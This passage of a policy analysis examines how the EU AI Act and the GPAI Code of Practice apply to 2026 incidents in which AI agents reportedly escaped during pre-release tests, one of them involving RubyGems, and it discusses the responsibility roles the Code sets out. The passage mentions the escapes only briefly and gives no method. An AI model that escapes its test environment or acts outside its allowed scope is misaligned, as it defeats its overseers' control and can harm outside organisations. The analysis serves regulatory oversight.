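The difficulty is partly legal, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents, since the agents escaped during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

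The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. The Act gives this view some support, because a company must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen long before release. This notification duty would make little sense if the Act covered only finished products. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also lists evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers.

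The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an escape. If an agent escaped a laboratory test and broke into a real company, the company running the test could therefore argue that the exemption still applied, even though the agent had affected the real world.

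An incident may be easier to deal with if the model was already on sale in Europe, because the company then had ordinary duties to assess and reduce its risks, and new evidence from a test would be relevant to those duties. The harder case is a model that exists only inside the company, which most worried Torchio and Goodger in 2025.

A recall would not help much with such a model, because it is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab pointed out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested holding OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises in the Code, including new safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could, for example, restrict a model's internet access until the company had fixed the problem. Relying on the Code is probably the most practical route for now, since both companies signed the safety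 chapter and its commitments cover development as well as release. But the Code is voluntary, so the AI Office would still have to base any order or fine on the Act.

### How the safety chapter works in practice

Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code, Daws (2026) reported on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The company has also pointed to its testing before release, its network of outside red-teamers and its system cards, public documents on a model's abilities and risks.

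Such accounts show which procedures a company has, but they are weak evidence that the procedures work. When OpenAI published this one, its agents had already interacted with RubyGems, and the report on that incident was missing. Outside researchers uncovered the gap, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had made public.

The Commission has started to explain what it expects in more detail. On 28 October it published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the safety chapter's rules about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code divides this responsibility into four parts:

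- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks, for instance through a board committee.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves and responding to incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risks, and checking on them.
- **Assurance:** telling the company's leadership whether the whole process is adequate, for example through an internal audit.

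The head of the research team might own the risk of an agent escaping, while a separate risk officer checks that the team has isolated its test environment. An auditor would later examine whether the risk officer checked properly. This is meant to keep the people who want to finish a test quickly from being the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

The Commission's report interprets the Code's wording and purpose, compares the Code's rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. The Code requires companies to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and this kind of guidance makes it harder for a company to comply just by assigning job titles. The report gives less attention to the requirement of a healthy risk culture.

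### Who was still defending the model rules?

The rightsholders' move to copyright law could have left the AI Act's model rules with fewer defenders. The timing in autumn 2026 encouraged rightsholders to concentrate on copyright. On 29 September the Commission opened a consultation on copyright questions, including the use of protected works in AI. It also covered pirated live events, payments to musicians, and scientific research (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Responses were due by 3 November, the day of Szpunar's opinion.

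That same autumn, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French centre CeSIA, three organisations concerned with AI safety or governance, wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the frontier-risk rules in full. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the strictest duties depended on companies' own declarations, so the EU should develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results.

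Uuk's summary of the letter lists no rightsholder or digital-rights group among the signatories and no demand about copyright. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which shares the letter's aims, so Uuk would have had little reason to leave out such an unusual ally. The letter therefore looks like another separate campaign.

The rightsholders' absence probably did little harm. They had never campaigned for the frontier-risk provisions specifically, and had defended them in 2024 only by asking governments to approve the whole Act. They also had not given up on the model rules, since they still needed the training-data summaries. Above all, the incidents gave the Commission its own reasons to defend the rules. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a pause so that safety research could catch up, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything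 in place" to enforce safeguards.

Rightsholders might matter more if legislators reopened the chapter on general-purpose models. But by then rightsholders might have a separate copyright law or a levy, and so less reason to object if companies asked to weaken the rest of the chapter.

Safety researchers and digital-rights advocates have joined the bodies that advise on the Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher known for his work on existential risk, chairs the Scientific Panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is its vice-chair. In November the separate Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, as one of its two co-chairs. The other co-chair came from a Portuguese AI company.
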